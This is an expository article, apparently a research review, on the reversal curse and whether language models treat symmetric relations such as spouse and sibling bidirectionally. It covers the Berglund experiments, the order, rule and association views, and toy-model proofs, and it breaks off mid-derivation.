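# Whether language models treat symmetric relations such as spouse and sibling bidirectionally

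## Symmetric relations and the reversal curse

The reversal curse is a failure of language models to recall a fact in the opposite order from the one in their training text. A model trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" can usually produce B when prompted with A, but often cannot produce A when prompted with B. Researchers have studied this failure mostly on facts whose two directions take different words, such as a person and a description, or a parent and a child. Symmetric relations such as spouse, sibling and "borders" use the same word in both directions, and each direction implies the other. If Ana is the spouse of Ben, then Ben is the spouse of Ana. Whether a model trained on one of these statements can supply the other therefore depends partly on what it has learned about the word "spouse", as well as about Ana and Ben.

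### Kinds of relation

The notation r(A, B) means that a relation r holds from A to B. A relation is symmetric if r(A, B) always implies r(B, A), as with "spouse of", and asymmetric if r(A, B) rules out r(B, A), as with "parent of". Many relations are neither. For example, Ana may admire Ben whether or not Ben admires her. The inverse of a relation is used to state the same fact with the names swapped, so "child of" is the inverse of "parent of". A symmetric relation is its own inverse, so the same word works in both directions.

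Terminology varies between papers. In *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, Yuan and Vlachos (2025) call "parent of" antisymmetric. Mathematicians use that word for a slightly weaker property, which allows both r(A, B) and r(B, A) when A and B are the same thing. The difference doesn't matter here because nobody is their own parent.

Test builders often classify relations by their data rather than their meanings. *CoDEx* (2020), a benchmark built on a knowledge graph (a database of facts stored as triples such as Ana, spouse, Ben), counts a relation as symmetric if at least half of its pairs also appear in reverse. The five relations that qualify are diplomatic relation, shares border with, sibling, spouse and unmarried partner. *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* (2023) uses a similar cut-off of one half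 for asymmetric relations, and gives a model credit only when it gets r(A, B) right and does not also affirm r(B, A). A cut-off like this partly measures how complete the database is, because an editor may enter a marriage on one partner's page and forget the other's, even though "spouse" is symmetric by meaning.

### Autoregressive and masked models

An autoregressive model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. It assigns a text the probability

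$$p(x_1, \dots, x_L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

GPT and Llama models learn to predict each token from the tokens before it. Training on "Ana is the spouse of Ben" makes such a model more likely to predict Ben after Ana, but the sentence doesn't require it to predict Ana after Ben.

A masked model is trained to restore randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so it will sometimes see the sentence with Ana hidden and Ben visible. BERT is the best-known older example. Newer masked diffusion models, such as LLaDA, write whole texts by starting with every token masked and filling them in over several passes. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, caution that learning to fill in hidden tokens does not by itself explain why these models reverse facts better, because the hidden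 name comes before Ben in the training sentence but after Ben in a reversed one.

### The 2023 experiments

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "reversal curse" and the standard tests for it, using GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-1.

In their first experiment, Berglund and colleagues used facts about invented people, which no model could have seen in earlier training. GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, for example Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty facts appeared only with the name first and thirty only with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that facts can be reversed. Each fact had thirty paraphrases per order, which made 3,600 short documents. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 (continued its training) on these documents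 and tested it on questions with new wording.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These figures are for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. The 50% looks weak partly because an exact match is harder to achieve on a long description than on a name. A model that scores zero could still give the correct name a slightly higher probability than other names. Berglund and colleagues tested for this by comparing the probability of the correct name with that of a random one, in four sizes of GPT-3 with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the twelve runs. A larger dataset of 40,000 documents did not help either.

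In the second experiment, which involved no fine-tuning, Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It identified the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 child–parent pairs. When asked for the child of each parent, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him when asked for her son.

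This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, and the researchers call it tentative. They did not know what GPT-4's training text contained. OpenAI may also have trained it to hold back information about private individuals, though the Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same gap. In addition, every child in the sample is famous, and most of the parents are known only through the child. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, also tested cases where the parent is the famous one. They had four open models score candidate names using sentences that began with the child and sentences that began with the parent. The child-first sentences gave better results when the child had an English Wikipedia article, while the parent-first sentences did better on 1,024 facts with a well-known parent and a child without an article. The two sets also differ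 in era and in the kinds of names they contain, so fame may not be the whole cause, but the result suggests that the celebrity gap depends heavily on whom people write about. One would expect a similar gap between a film star and the film star's spouse, even though marriage is symmetric.

The fine-tuning result also holds for newer models. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the invented-people test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored close to zero on reversals. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had been prediction targets in training, regardless of the description in the question. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned several models on parent–child pairs in one order. Qwen-3.5 4B, an autoregressive model built for reasoning, scored 99% or more in the trained order and 3% or less in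 the other. The masked model LLaDA scored between 43% and 49% in the untrained order.

Letting a model reason before it answers helps somewhat. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented people. Without reasoning, the model failed even with sixteen attempts per question. After they trained it to reason before answering, it went through names it had learned, recalled the description attached to each, and stopped when one fitted. This avoids the reversal problem because every step goes from name to description, the direction the model was trained on. Accuracy on a single attempt remained low, since the model has to generate the right name and then check it correctly.

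### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 each statement in one order, along with three worked examples, and asked for it in the other order. All four model sizes scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one. Lampinen and colleagues put their whole training set into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it reversed the facts almost without error. So these models can reverse a statement in the prompt, but they cannot retrieve a fact learned in training when asked for it in the opposite order. A test of whether a model has learned a marriage in both directions must therefore keep the marriage out of the prompt.

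It is less clear how far the reversal curse is a failure of logic. Berglund and colleagues present "A is B" as a statement of identity, which is symmetric. They also concede that nobody can test directly whether a model has deduced "B is A", because models learn to predict what people would write, and a model might make the deduction without showing it in its output. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that English sentences can rarely be reversed without changing their meaning. For example, saying that a mental illness is the same as a physical illness makes a different point from saying the reverse. This objection has some force for "is" but much less for "is the spouse of" or "borders", which makes symmetric relations a good choice for the test, since the swapped sentence may sound odd or change the emphasis but remains true.

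### One sentence and four queries

Another reason to study symmetric relations is that reversing a question about parenthood usually changes two things at once. Going from "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" to "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" changes which name the model has to produce and also replaces "mother" with "son". The model could fail because of the order of the names or because it doesn't know how the two words are connected. A symmetric relation uses the same word in both directions, so one can vary the order and the need for symmetry separately.

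Suppose a model's only training data about Ana and Ben is the sentence "Ana is the spouse of Ben." A forward query gives the model Ana, the name that comes first in the sentence, and asks for Ben. A reverse query gives it Ben and asks for Ana.

| Query | Right answer | Order of the names | Needs symmetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana is the spouse of __" | Ben | Forward | No |
| "Who is the spouse of Ana?" | Ben | Forward | Yes |
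| "Who is the spouse of Ben?" | Ana | Reverse | No |
| "Ben is the spouse of __" | Ana | Reverse | Yes |

Suppose a model is trained on "Ana is the spouse of Ben." To complete "Ana is the spouse of __", it only has to finish that sentence. Taken literally, "Who is the spouse of Ana?" also requires symmetry, because the model must infer that Ben is the spouse of Ana. Human readers make this inference without noticing, so the two prompts are easy to mistake for the same request. The names still come in the trained order, however, with Ana given and Ben to be found.

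Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "Ana is the spouse of Ben." The question "Who is the spouse of Ben?" requires no inference, because the sentence states the answer. But the model has to recall Ana when given Ben, and left-to-right training on that sentence only trains it to predict Ben from Ana. Completing "Ben is the spouse of __" requires both this reverse recall and the inference that if Ana is Ben's spouse, Ben is Ana's.

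In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew this distinction between the order of the names and the logic of the relation in an experiment on models trained from scratch. *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) separated word order from the choice between "parent" and "child" on the celebrity pairs.

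The table shows what a query logically requires, but a model may answer correctly without using that logic. If training has only associated the name Ben with the name Ana, the model may answer "Ben" to almost any question about Ana, including "Who is the spouse of Ana?". A correct answer about a spouse is therefore weak evidence until the same model has been tested on an asymmetric relation such as parent. After training on "Ana is the parent of Ben", the model should not answer "Ben" to "Who is the parent of Ana?" or complete "Ben is the parent of __" with "Ana". A model that gives those answers is overgenerating, which means treating an asymmetric relation as if it were symmetric.

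### What "bidirectional" can mean

A model may treat marriage "bidirectionally" in some senses of the word but not others.

Treating a symmetric relation bidirectionally can mean that a model answers both ways, naming Ben when asked about Ana and Ana when asked about Ben. A model can do this with no notion of symmetry if its training text contained both sentences, because it only has to recall them. Even a model that saw only one of the sentences and answers both ways may store the two directions separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) finds signs of this in models that do reverse facts. A model that fails to answer in one direction may still have learned the link in the other. The models in Seo and Lim's study rarely named a true child when completing a sentence such as "Susana Dosamantes's child is". Yet when Seo and Lim gave them 64 candidate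 children and measured how strongly each name predicted the parent, the top-scoring candidate was a true child for 88% of 512 parents.

Treating a relation as symmetric can also mean judging correctly whether the swapped sentence follows. Given "Ana is the spouse of Ben" in the prompt, the model has to say whether "Ben is the spouse of Ana" must also be true. For "parent of", it should say no. Yuan and Vlachos built a dataset of such judgements from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and found that language models performed at about chance level. The task doesn't require the model to recall any facts, so the reversal curse can't explain a low score.

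In the strictest sense, a model treats a symmetric relation bidirectionally if it infers a direction it has never seen from one it has. For example, a model trained on "Ana is the spouse of Ben" would infer "Ben is the spouse of Ana" without having seen it. Testing this requires control over the training text, which is possible with invented people but nearly impossible with celebrities. Scores on real spouses and siblings therefore show whether a model answers in both directions, but not whether it inferred one from the other.

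Models can sometimes infer the reverse of a fact indirectly, even when the fact is invented. Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning gave some success on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of related knowledge. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, and can use that to infer that eagles are birds. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore distinguish "strict" reversals, which can't be inferred from such related facts. For a married couple, a shared surname or a child mentioned with both parents would allow this kind of inference.

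### Where the everyday examples go wrong

"Husband of" and "wife of" are an inverse pair, not a symmetric relation: if Ben is the husband of Ana, Ana is the wife of Ben, and the model has to know both words and how they are connected. (Between two men, "husband of" does hold in both directions, so strictly it is neither symmetric nor asymmetric.) Zhu and colleagues class the pair as inverse, while *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) calls husband/wife a symmetric relation. The 2024 paper on permutation training uses "symmetric relationship" even for parent and child. A result about "symmetric relations" may therefore concern inverse pairs, and a paper's examples are a better guide than its labels to which kind of relation it tested.

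"Brother" has a similar problem. Carl can be Dana's brother while Dana is Carl's sister, so the relation is symmetric only between males. Zhu and colleagues list it as symmetric, along with "friend" and "spouse". That label is accurate for their data, because the people are strings of made-up tokens with no sex and the training set includes the brother relation in both directions, but it would not be accurate for ordinary text.

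Sibling and "borders" are properly symmetric, but questions about them can have several right answers. If someone has three siblings, a test that accepts only the name in the training sentence will mark the other two wrong. Berglund and colleagues had the same problem when asking for a parent's child, since a parent may have several, so they asked the model each question ten times to give it more chances to name the celebrity child. Seo and Lim accept any of the parent's children. The two directions can also differ in difficulty. Portugal has one land neighbour and Spain has several, so a model could do better on "Portugal borders __" than on "Spain borders __" for that reason alone.

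The spouse relation mostly avoids this problem because people usually have one spouse at a time. Marriage is symmetric at any given time, but marriages end, and training text comes from many different times. If Ana and Ben divorce and Ben marries Dora, older articles about Ana will name Ben as her spouse, and newer articles about Ben will name Dora as his. A model trained on both may answer "Ben" when asked for Ana's spouse and "Dora" when asked for Ben's. This would look like a failure to treat marriage as symmetric, although the model has only mixed up the dates.

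## Three positions and what each predicts

Researchers disagree about what a model learns from reading "Ana is the spouse of Ben". On the order view, it learns only to go from Ana to Ben, because training order decides what a model can recall, even for marriage. On the rule view, a model can learn from other couples that marriage is symmetric and apply this to a couple it has read about in only one order. On the association view, a model that answers correctly in both directions has either read the fact in both orders or linked the two names, and neither requires any notion of symmetry. Most people who hold these views were explaining the reversal curse in general, so their arguments have to be extended to cover marriage.

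### The order view

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of language models, found the reversal curse unsurprising. In his account, a model stores a fact as an entry in a one-way look-up table. For the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the model's early layers combine "Tom" and "Cruise" and recognise the name. A neuron that responds to this combination then makes "Mary" the likely next word, followed by "Lee" and "Pfeiffer".

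In this account, a model recognises a name using weights that read the input, mostly in early layers, and produces a name using weights that write the output, mostly in later ones. Training on the sentence strengthens the path from recognising Cruise to producing Pfeiffer. The path from recognising Pfeiffer to producing Cruise runs through different weights, and learning to predict the sentence does not require changing them. Nanda could not see any reasonable way for a model to implement symmetry.

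Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation. Training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. It would make sense to change the representation of B as well, but they call the training step "myopic" because it adjusts the weights to predict B from A, regardless of whether the model will later have to predict A from B. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* analyses the same problem mathematically in simplified models.

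None of this depends on the relation, because "spouse" appears between the two names just as "parent" would, and the training step works the same way. Berglund and colleagues suggest testing other relations that models should fail to reverse if the reversal curse is general. One of their examples, several people being "in the same group", is symmetric.

The order view also explains why models can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt. Nanda points out that in this case the model can look back at the first name and copy it, so it doesn't need an entry in the table.

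### The rule view

The rule view starts from the whole training text instead of a single training step. People vary the order in which they mention things, so a text that contains "A is B" is more likely than chance to contain "B is A" too. Berglund and colleagues state this as an inequality. Applied to a couple whose marriage appears in the training text, it becomes

$$P(\text{Ben is the spouse of Ana}) > P(\text{Ben is the spouse of Carla}),$$

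where Carla is a name picked at random. A model that exploited this pattern would predict text better than one that ignored it. Berglund and colleagues call this meta-learning, which here means learning from many facts how facts tend to behave and applying the lesson to a new one. They conclude that autoregressive models are not good at it. But their evidence concerns names and descriptions joined by "is", and the pattern should be more dependable for "spouse", where the swapped statement is always true.

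They also allow for the rule view in a footnote to their explanation. They write that their argument about myopic training does not rule out a "meta-learning" account in which the model stores information about A and B symmetrically and so avoids the reversal curse. They don't say how this would work. Perhaps earlier training on many couples has shaped the weights so that any change to Ana's spouse also changes Ben's. A myopic step on a new couple would then teach the model both directions, even though it was only correcting one prediction. Nanda assumes that the two directions use different weights, which a defender of the rule view would have to deny.

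For Zhu and colleagues, whether the rule view holds depends on how much text shows the logic of a relation, for example by stating a friendship in both directions. They suggest that a model with few such examples memorises which names occur together, but can switch to a rule that it can reuse for new people once it has seen enough varied examples.

The distinction between logic and word order allows a mixed position. A model might have learned that marriage is symmetric and still be unable to name Ana as Ben's spouse, because it cannot recall the sentence to which the rule applies. One can therefore hold the rule view about the meaning of "spouse" and the order view about recall. The two views conflict only over the stronger claim that a learned rule lets the model recall a fact in a direction absent from its training data.

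### The association view

The association view mainly explains apparent successes. In its simplest form, it holds that the model answers in both directions because its training data states the relation in both directions. Berglund and colleagues note that useful information tends to appear many times and in different orders, which may hide the reversal curse in practice. For example, if two well-known people are married, each will have a biography that names the other. In Nanda's terms, the model would have two unconnected entries in its table.

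People may also rely on seeing facts in both orders more than they realise. Owain Evans, who co-wrote the reversal curse paper, guessed that people also learn in one direction, though he called this highly speculative. On this account, someone learning Spanish practises both orders by repeating "casa, house, casa, house", and people have met most of the facts they retain in both orders. If Evans is right, the ease with which people get from "A is married to B" to "B is married to A" is not good evidence that they store the relation symmetrically.

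In the other form of the view, the relation plays hardly any role. Text about a couple contains many sentences that put Ben before Ana without mentioning the marriage, such as "Ben and Ana moved to Leeds". These could make the model more likely to produce Ana's name after Ben's, so it would answer correctly when asked for Ben's spouse. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one of Berglund and colleagues argued that such a link between names would be useful even for one-way relations, because if A is B's mother, sentences such as "B knows A" or "B is related to A" are likely to be true.

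Only an asymmetric relation such as "parent" can distinguish association from a rule, because a model relying on association would wrongly apply the relation in both directions. However, if every sentence a model has read puts Ana before Ben, the association view predicts the same failure as the order view.

### Do ordinary sentences reverse?

The rule view assumes that the text gives a model good grounds for predicting the reversed statement. Several commenters in the LessWrong discussion doubted this. One, Portia, pointed out that English grammar often doesn't show whether a relation can be reversed. Everyday English has no equivalent of the logical symbol for "if and only if", so readers have to rely on what the words mean. Another observed that "the apple is red" does not become "red is the apple". A third argued that if 20,000 people said that A is B and nobody ever said that B is A,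 one would suspect that something was wrong with saying that B is A.

Evans replied to Portia that even when it is unclear whether a sentence can be reversed, a model should make the reversed answer somewhat more likely, and the fine-tuned models had not done so at all. Portia answered that a model trained only on words, without access to what they refer to, may be poor at distinguishing which uses of "is" can be reversed. That may well be true, but it doesn't fully answer Evans's point, because such a model would still predict better if it gave the correct name slightly more probability than a random one. The argument from silence is harder to dismiss because it offers a reason for the probability to stay low. It is weaker for marriages, where one-sided coverage usually means that only one partner is famous.

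Readers of the linguistics blog Language Log had a similar discussion of Berglund and colleagues' paper. One defended the models' failure as proper caution, because "is" often marks membership of a group, as in "Socrates is a man". Another, Thomas Shaw, replied that always reversing would be just as bad, and that a system capable of reasoning should be able to tell the cases apart. A third pointed out that the wording could help, since "the composer of" suggests identity and "a man" suggests membership.

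Linguists and psychologists have a more general version of the objection. Tversky argued in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that people do not treat even similarity, a standard example of a symmetric relation, as symmetric. In a statement of the form "a is like b", b is the point of reference, and people prefer to put the more prominent thing there. They say that the son resembles the father and that an ellipse is like a circle, but seldom the reverse. People also judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea.

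*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* applies this line of thought to language models. "Night and day" suggests a contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. If swapping two words can change the meaning of such a simple phrase, there is little reason to expect a model trained on ordinary text to treat swapped sentences as interchangeable. But the paper concedes that it may be reasonable to expect "truly symmetric knowledge" to be reversible.

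### Spouse and sibling as exceptions

Jeon and colleagues point out that exchanging A and B is a fair test only if the original fact supports the exchanged one. Otherwise, the test may reward a model for reversing facts it shouldn't. "Spouse" and "sibling" meet this condition because both relations are symmetric.

Symmetric words are not rare. Hafri and colleagues find them in nearly every part of speech, with examples such as "cousin", "marry", "similar" and "near". *Inferring symmetry in natural language* (2020) notes that "John met Mark" implies that Mark met John, while "Gab kissed Anna" leaves open whether Anna kissed Gab. Adding that they kissed "simultaneously" implies that she did. A model would therefore need to learn which words are always symmetric and which depend on context.

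English text contains some evidence of which words are symmetric. *Symmetry and Symmetrical Predicates* (Gleitman and Partee, 2020) describes a test for such words, which is whether they can take a plural subject with no object and still describe something mutual. "Pat and Chris are siblings" means that they are siblings of each other, whereas "Pat and Chris are mothers" does not mean that they are each other's mothers. A model could learn this difference from text alone, which partly answers Portia's complaint about grammar. The clue is imperfect because "friend", "kiss" and "brother" also pass the test, although friendship and kissing can be one-sided and a brother may have a sister. A model that relied on this clue would wrongly treat those words as always symmetric, but would not make that mistake with "parent".

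*Similar, and similar concepts* (1996), by Lila Gleitman and three colleagues, is a good reply to Tversky. It found the same apparent asymmetry for 20 words that people think of as symmetric, including "equal" and "identical". Equality is plainly symmetric, so the asymmetry must come from something other than the word's meaning. The researchers traced it to the position of the nouns. When people read "The zup is similar to the rif", they tended to judge the rif more important, more famous and older, although both nouns are made up. They would presumably favour the zup if the nouns changed places.

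"Ana is married to Ben" and "Ben is married to Ana" state the same fact but can differ in emphasis. The first presents Ben as the point of reference, which is natural if he is the better known of the two. With other verbs, the order can suggest more. Listeners tend to blame the scooter if they hear that "the scooter collided with the bus", and the bus if they hear the reverse. Gleitman and Partee note that "marry" is more balanced because both people have to take part willingly, whichever one is named first.

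Emphasis still affects what a language model learns, because the model learns what people are likely to write. If writers usually put the better-known partner in the same place, one order will be rare, and the model will see fewer couples named in both orders from which to learn the rule. But emphasis cannot explain every failure. A prompt such as "Ben is the spouse of __" already uses the unusual order, and emphasis gives the model no reason to complete it with a stranger's name instead of Ana's. Ana is also the right answer to "Who is Ben's spouse?", however the original sentence was arranged.

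### The four disputed points

The three views disagree most clearly about recall, overgeneration, representation and editing.

Recall can be tested with a reverse query about a couple that the model has read about in only one order. A made-up word is useful for testing overgeneration because the model cannot have seen it before. Suppose the training text shows, through many other pairs, that "florp of" never holds in both directions. After reading "Ana is the florp of Ben", the model should not answer "Ben" when asked who is the florp of Ana.

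The dispute over representation is about whether the model has an internal representation of marriage in general. One LessWrong commenter suggested giving equivalent things opposite vectors (lists of numbers), so that multiplying by −1 turns either one into the other. This would work for a couple but not for three siblings, because if Ben's and Carl's vectors were both the opposite of Ana's, Ben and Carl would have the same vector.

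*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* examines a more flexible form, in which each relation has its own matrix. If $a$ and $b$ are the vectors for Ana and Ben and $M_r$ is the matrix for relation $r$, one can score the statement r(A, B) as $a^\top M_r b$. Swapping the names gives

$$b^\top M_r a = a^\top M_r^\top b.$$

The inverse relation therefore uses the same matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, so the matrix for "husband" also yields one for "wife". If the relation is symmetric, this exchange leaves the matrix unchanged, and both directions of every marriage get the same score. A model with such a matrix for "spouse" would come close to what the rule view describes. The order view predicts separate links instead. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* offers a related conjecture, that models represent the same concept inconsistently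 and entangle it with others.

The editing test starts with a model that correctly names Ben as Ana's spouse and Ana as Ben's. A researcher then edits the model to change Ana's spouse to Dora, and asks it who Dora's and Ben's spouses are. In the table, "the rule view" refers to the stronger version, in which the rule also governs what the model can recall.

| Disputed point | Order view | Rule view | Association view |
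|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall:** can the model name Ben's spouse after reading only "Ana is the spouse of Ben"? | No, as with any other relation | Yes, if it has learned the rule from enough other couples | No, unless other text puts Ben before Ana |
| **Overgeneration:** after "Ana is the florp of Ben", does it name Ben as the florp of Ana? | No firm prediction, since the names are in the trained order | No, because it has learned that "florp" is one-way | Yes, if it relies on the link between the names |
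| **Representation:** what does it store about a marriage? | A separate link for each direction it has read | A form shared by all marriages that covers both directions | A link between the names that ignores the relation, or two separate facts |
| **Editing:** what happens when Ana's spouse becomes Dora? | Only the answer about Ana changes | Dora's spouse becomes Ana, and Ben's is no longer Ana | Ben's spouse is still Ana; Dora may also appear in answers to unrelated questions about Ana |

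## Why next-token training stores a married pair in one direction

On the order view, a model that has read only "Ana is married to Ben" cannot name Ben's spouse. The argument starts from the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. For an autoregressive model, the loss on a sentence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the sentence, and the model builds that probability from left to right. If each name is a single token, the two names contribute

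$$-\log p(\text{Ana}) - \log p(\text{Ben} \mid \text{Ana is married to}).$$

Reducing the first term makes the model more likely to start with "Ana", and reducing the second makes it more likely to predict "Ben" after "Ana is married to". Neither term contains the probability of "Ana" given "Ben", so training on this sentence never directly raises that probability.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace the problem to how a model splits up a probability. By the chain rule,

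$$p(\text{Ana}, \text{Ben}) = p(\text{Ana})\,p(\text{Ben} \mid \text{Ana}) = p(\text{Ben})\,p(\text{Ana} \mid \text{Ben}).$$

The two products must be equal in any consistent set of probabilities. But a language model uses its weights to compute each conditional probability separately, and nothing in the loss forces the products to be equal. The model can therefore estimate the first product almost perfectly while its estimate of the second is useless.

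### A memory with four names

A small example with four people, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan, shows what happens in the weights. The model's only weights are a table of scores, with a row for each name it could have just read and a column for each name it could produce next. The softmax function turns a row of scores into probabilities by giving each name a share proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. All scores start at zero, so every name starts with a probability of 25%.

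The training data contains Ana and Ben only in that order, and Carla and Dan in both orders. With a learning rate of 1, each training step adds $1 - p$ to the score of the correct name, where $p$ is that name's current probability. The step also lowers the score of every other name in that row by that name's current probability, and leaves the other rows unchanged. One step on each of the three examples gives this table.

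| Name read | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **Ben** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Carla** | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| **Dan** | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

The probability of Ben after Ana is now 48%. A second step raises it to 65%, and further training brings it arbitrarily close to 100%. Ben's row stays at zero however long training lasts, because Ben never comes first. After Ben, the model therefore still gives 25% to each of the four names, including Ben's own. Carla and Dan don't change this, because their two directions are stored in two other entries.

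Real models represent names as vectors instead of giving each one a row, but the picture carries over fairly well. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes a weight matrix inside a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) as an associative memory,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top,$$

where $u_i$ is the vector for an input such as Ana, $v_j$ is the vector for an output such as Ben, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the link. Gradient descent, the standard training method, produces memories of roughly this form. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) treats a layer of a language model in the same way, as a memory that maps subjects to their properties. The link from Ana to Ben is the term $v_{\text{Ben}}u_{\text{Ana}}^\top$, and the link back would be a different term, $v_{\text{Ana}}u_{\text{Ben}}^\top$.

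The two terms are completely independent only if different names have vectors at right angles. Otherwise, storing the forward link also adds slightly to the reverse link. The amount added, as a fraction of the forward link, is the overlap of the two input vectors times the overlap of the two output vectors. Random vectors with 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so this fraction would be around a thousandth, too little to rank Ana above thousands of other names.

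### Proofs for two simple models

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* formalizes this picture in theorems. Its first model resembles the four-name table, but each token $x$ is a random $d$-dimensional vector. The score of $y$ after $x$ is $x^\top \Theta y$, where training adjusts the matrix $\Theta$. The training data has $n$ pairs, each in both orders except the first, which appears only as $x_1$ followed by $y_1$.

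Let $L_t$ be the average training loss at time $t$, and let $L^{\text{rev}}_t = -\log p(x_1 \mid y_1)$ be the loss on the one missing order. For any small positive number $\epsilon$, if $d$ is large enough and the starting weights are small, then with high probability

$$\frac{L^{\text{rev}}_t}{L^{\text{rev}}_0} \ge \left(\frac{L_t}{L_0}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

throughout training. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and training has cut the loss to a thousandth of its starting value. The loss on the missing order is then still at least $0.001^{0.01}$, or 93%, of where it began.

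The second model is a one-layer transformer that reads a name $x_1$ and a relation word $x_2$ and predicts another name. The relation words are a pair of inverses, such as "parent" and "child". With a vocabulary of $M$ tokens, the predictions depend on an $M \times M$ matrix $Y$:

$$p(x \mid x_1, x_2) = \frac{\exp(Y_{x_1,x})}{\sum_{x'} \exp(Y_{x_1,x'})}.$$

The relation word $x_2$ does not appear on the right-hand side because, in this model, it only directs attention to earlier tokens, and the name is the only one. The entry for Ana and Ben starts at zero and grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, while Ben's whole row stays at zero if Ben never comes first. The probability of Ben after Ana approaches 1, but the probability of Ana after Ben never exceeds $1/M$, the rate of a random guess. Since the relation word has no effect, the proof still holds when "spouse" replaces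 both inverse words, so it also covers symmetric relations.

The theorem's main weakness as evidence against the rule view is that its model ignores the relation word. Such a model cannot learn or store the rule that marriage is symmetric and parenthood is not, so its failure to use that rule is unsurprising. The theorem shows that next-token training does not produce reversal by itself, but a larger model might still learn to reverse from other examples.

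The same paper reports an experiment with a 24-layer GPT-2-style model, which has ample capacity to represent a rule linking the two orders. The researchers trained it on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order, using single made-up tokens for the names and two inverse relation tokens. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but on the missing orders of the 60 pairs it did no better than uniform random guessing, averaged over ten runs. This is better evidence for the order view than the theorems are, though 140 examples may be too few for a model to learn the rule.

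### When both directions use the same word

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer in which the relation word does affect the answer. Its Theorem 3.3 concerns $N$ couples, with wives $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and husbands $b_1, \dots, b_N$. The relation $r_+$ ("husband") maps $a_i$ to $b_i$, and $r_-$ ("wife") maps $b_i$ to $a_i$. The model is trained only on the questions $[a_i, r_+]$, whose answers are $b_i$, and tested on the questions $[b_i, r_-]$.

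Each name $s$ has a vector $z_s$ with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and so does $r_+$. For the other relation, Ma and colleagues set $z_{r_-} = -z_{r_+}$, on the assumption that pretraining places opposite relations in opposite directions. The model gives equal attention to the name and the relation, so its scores for a question $[s, r]$ are the entries of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}Wz_s + \tfrac{1}{2}Wz_r,$$

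where $W$ is the product of two trained matrices. The margin $h_{[s,r],s'}(W)$ is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong answer $s'$.

Many different matrices $W$ would answer all the training questions correctly, so the result depends on which one training finds. According to an earlier theorem that Ma and colleagues build on, $W$ approaches the direction of the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those with every training margin at least 1. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and keeping it small favours matrices with simple, repetitive structure. Let $W^+$ be that matrix for the forward questions alone. If there are at least two couples and $W^+$ is unique, then

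$$h_{[b,r_-],a}(W^+) = 0$$

for every husband $b$ and every wife $a$ other than his own. Asked for Ben's wife, the model gives Ana exactly the same score as every other wife.

The theorem uses two relation words, and Ma and colleagues do not work out the case of one. The following derivation is not theirs, but it starts from their equations. Let a single word, "spouse", serve in both directions, with its own vector $z_{\text{sp}}$. Ben never appears as the given name in training, so $Wz_{\text{Ben}}$ plays no part in any training margin. One can set it to zero without changing those margins, and doing so cannot increase the nuclear norm. If the smallest matrix is unique, it must therefore already have $Wz_{\text{Ben}} = 0$. The scores for "Ben's spouse" are then

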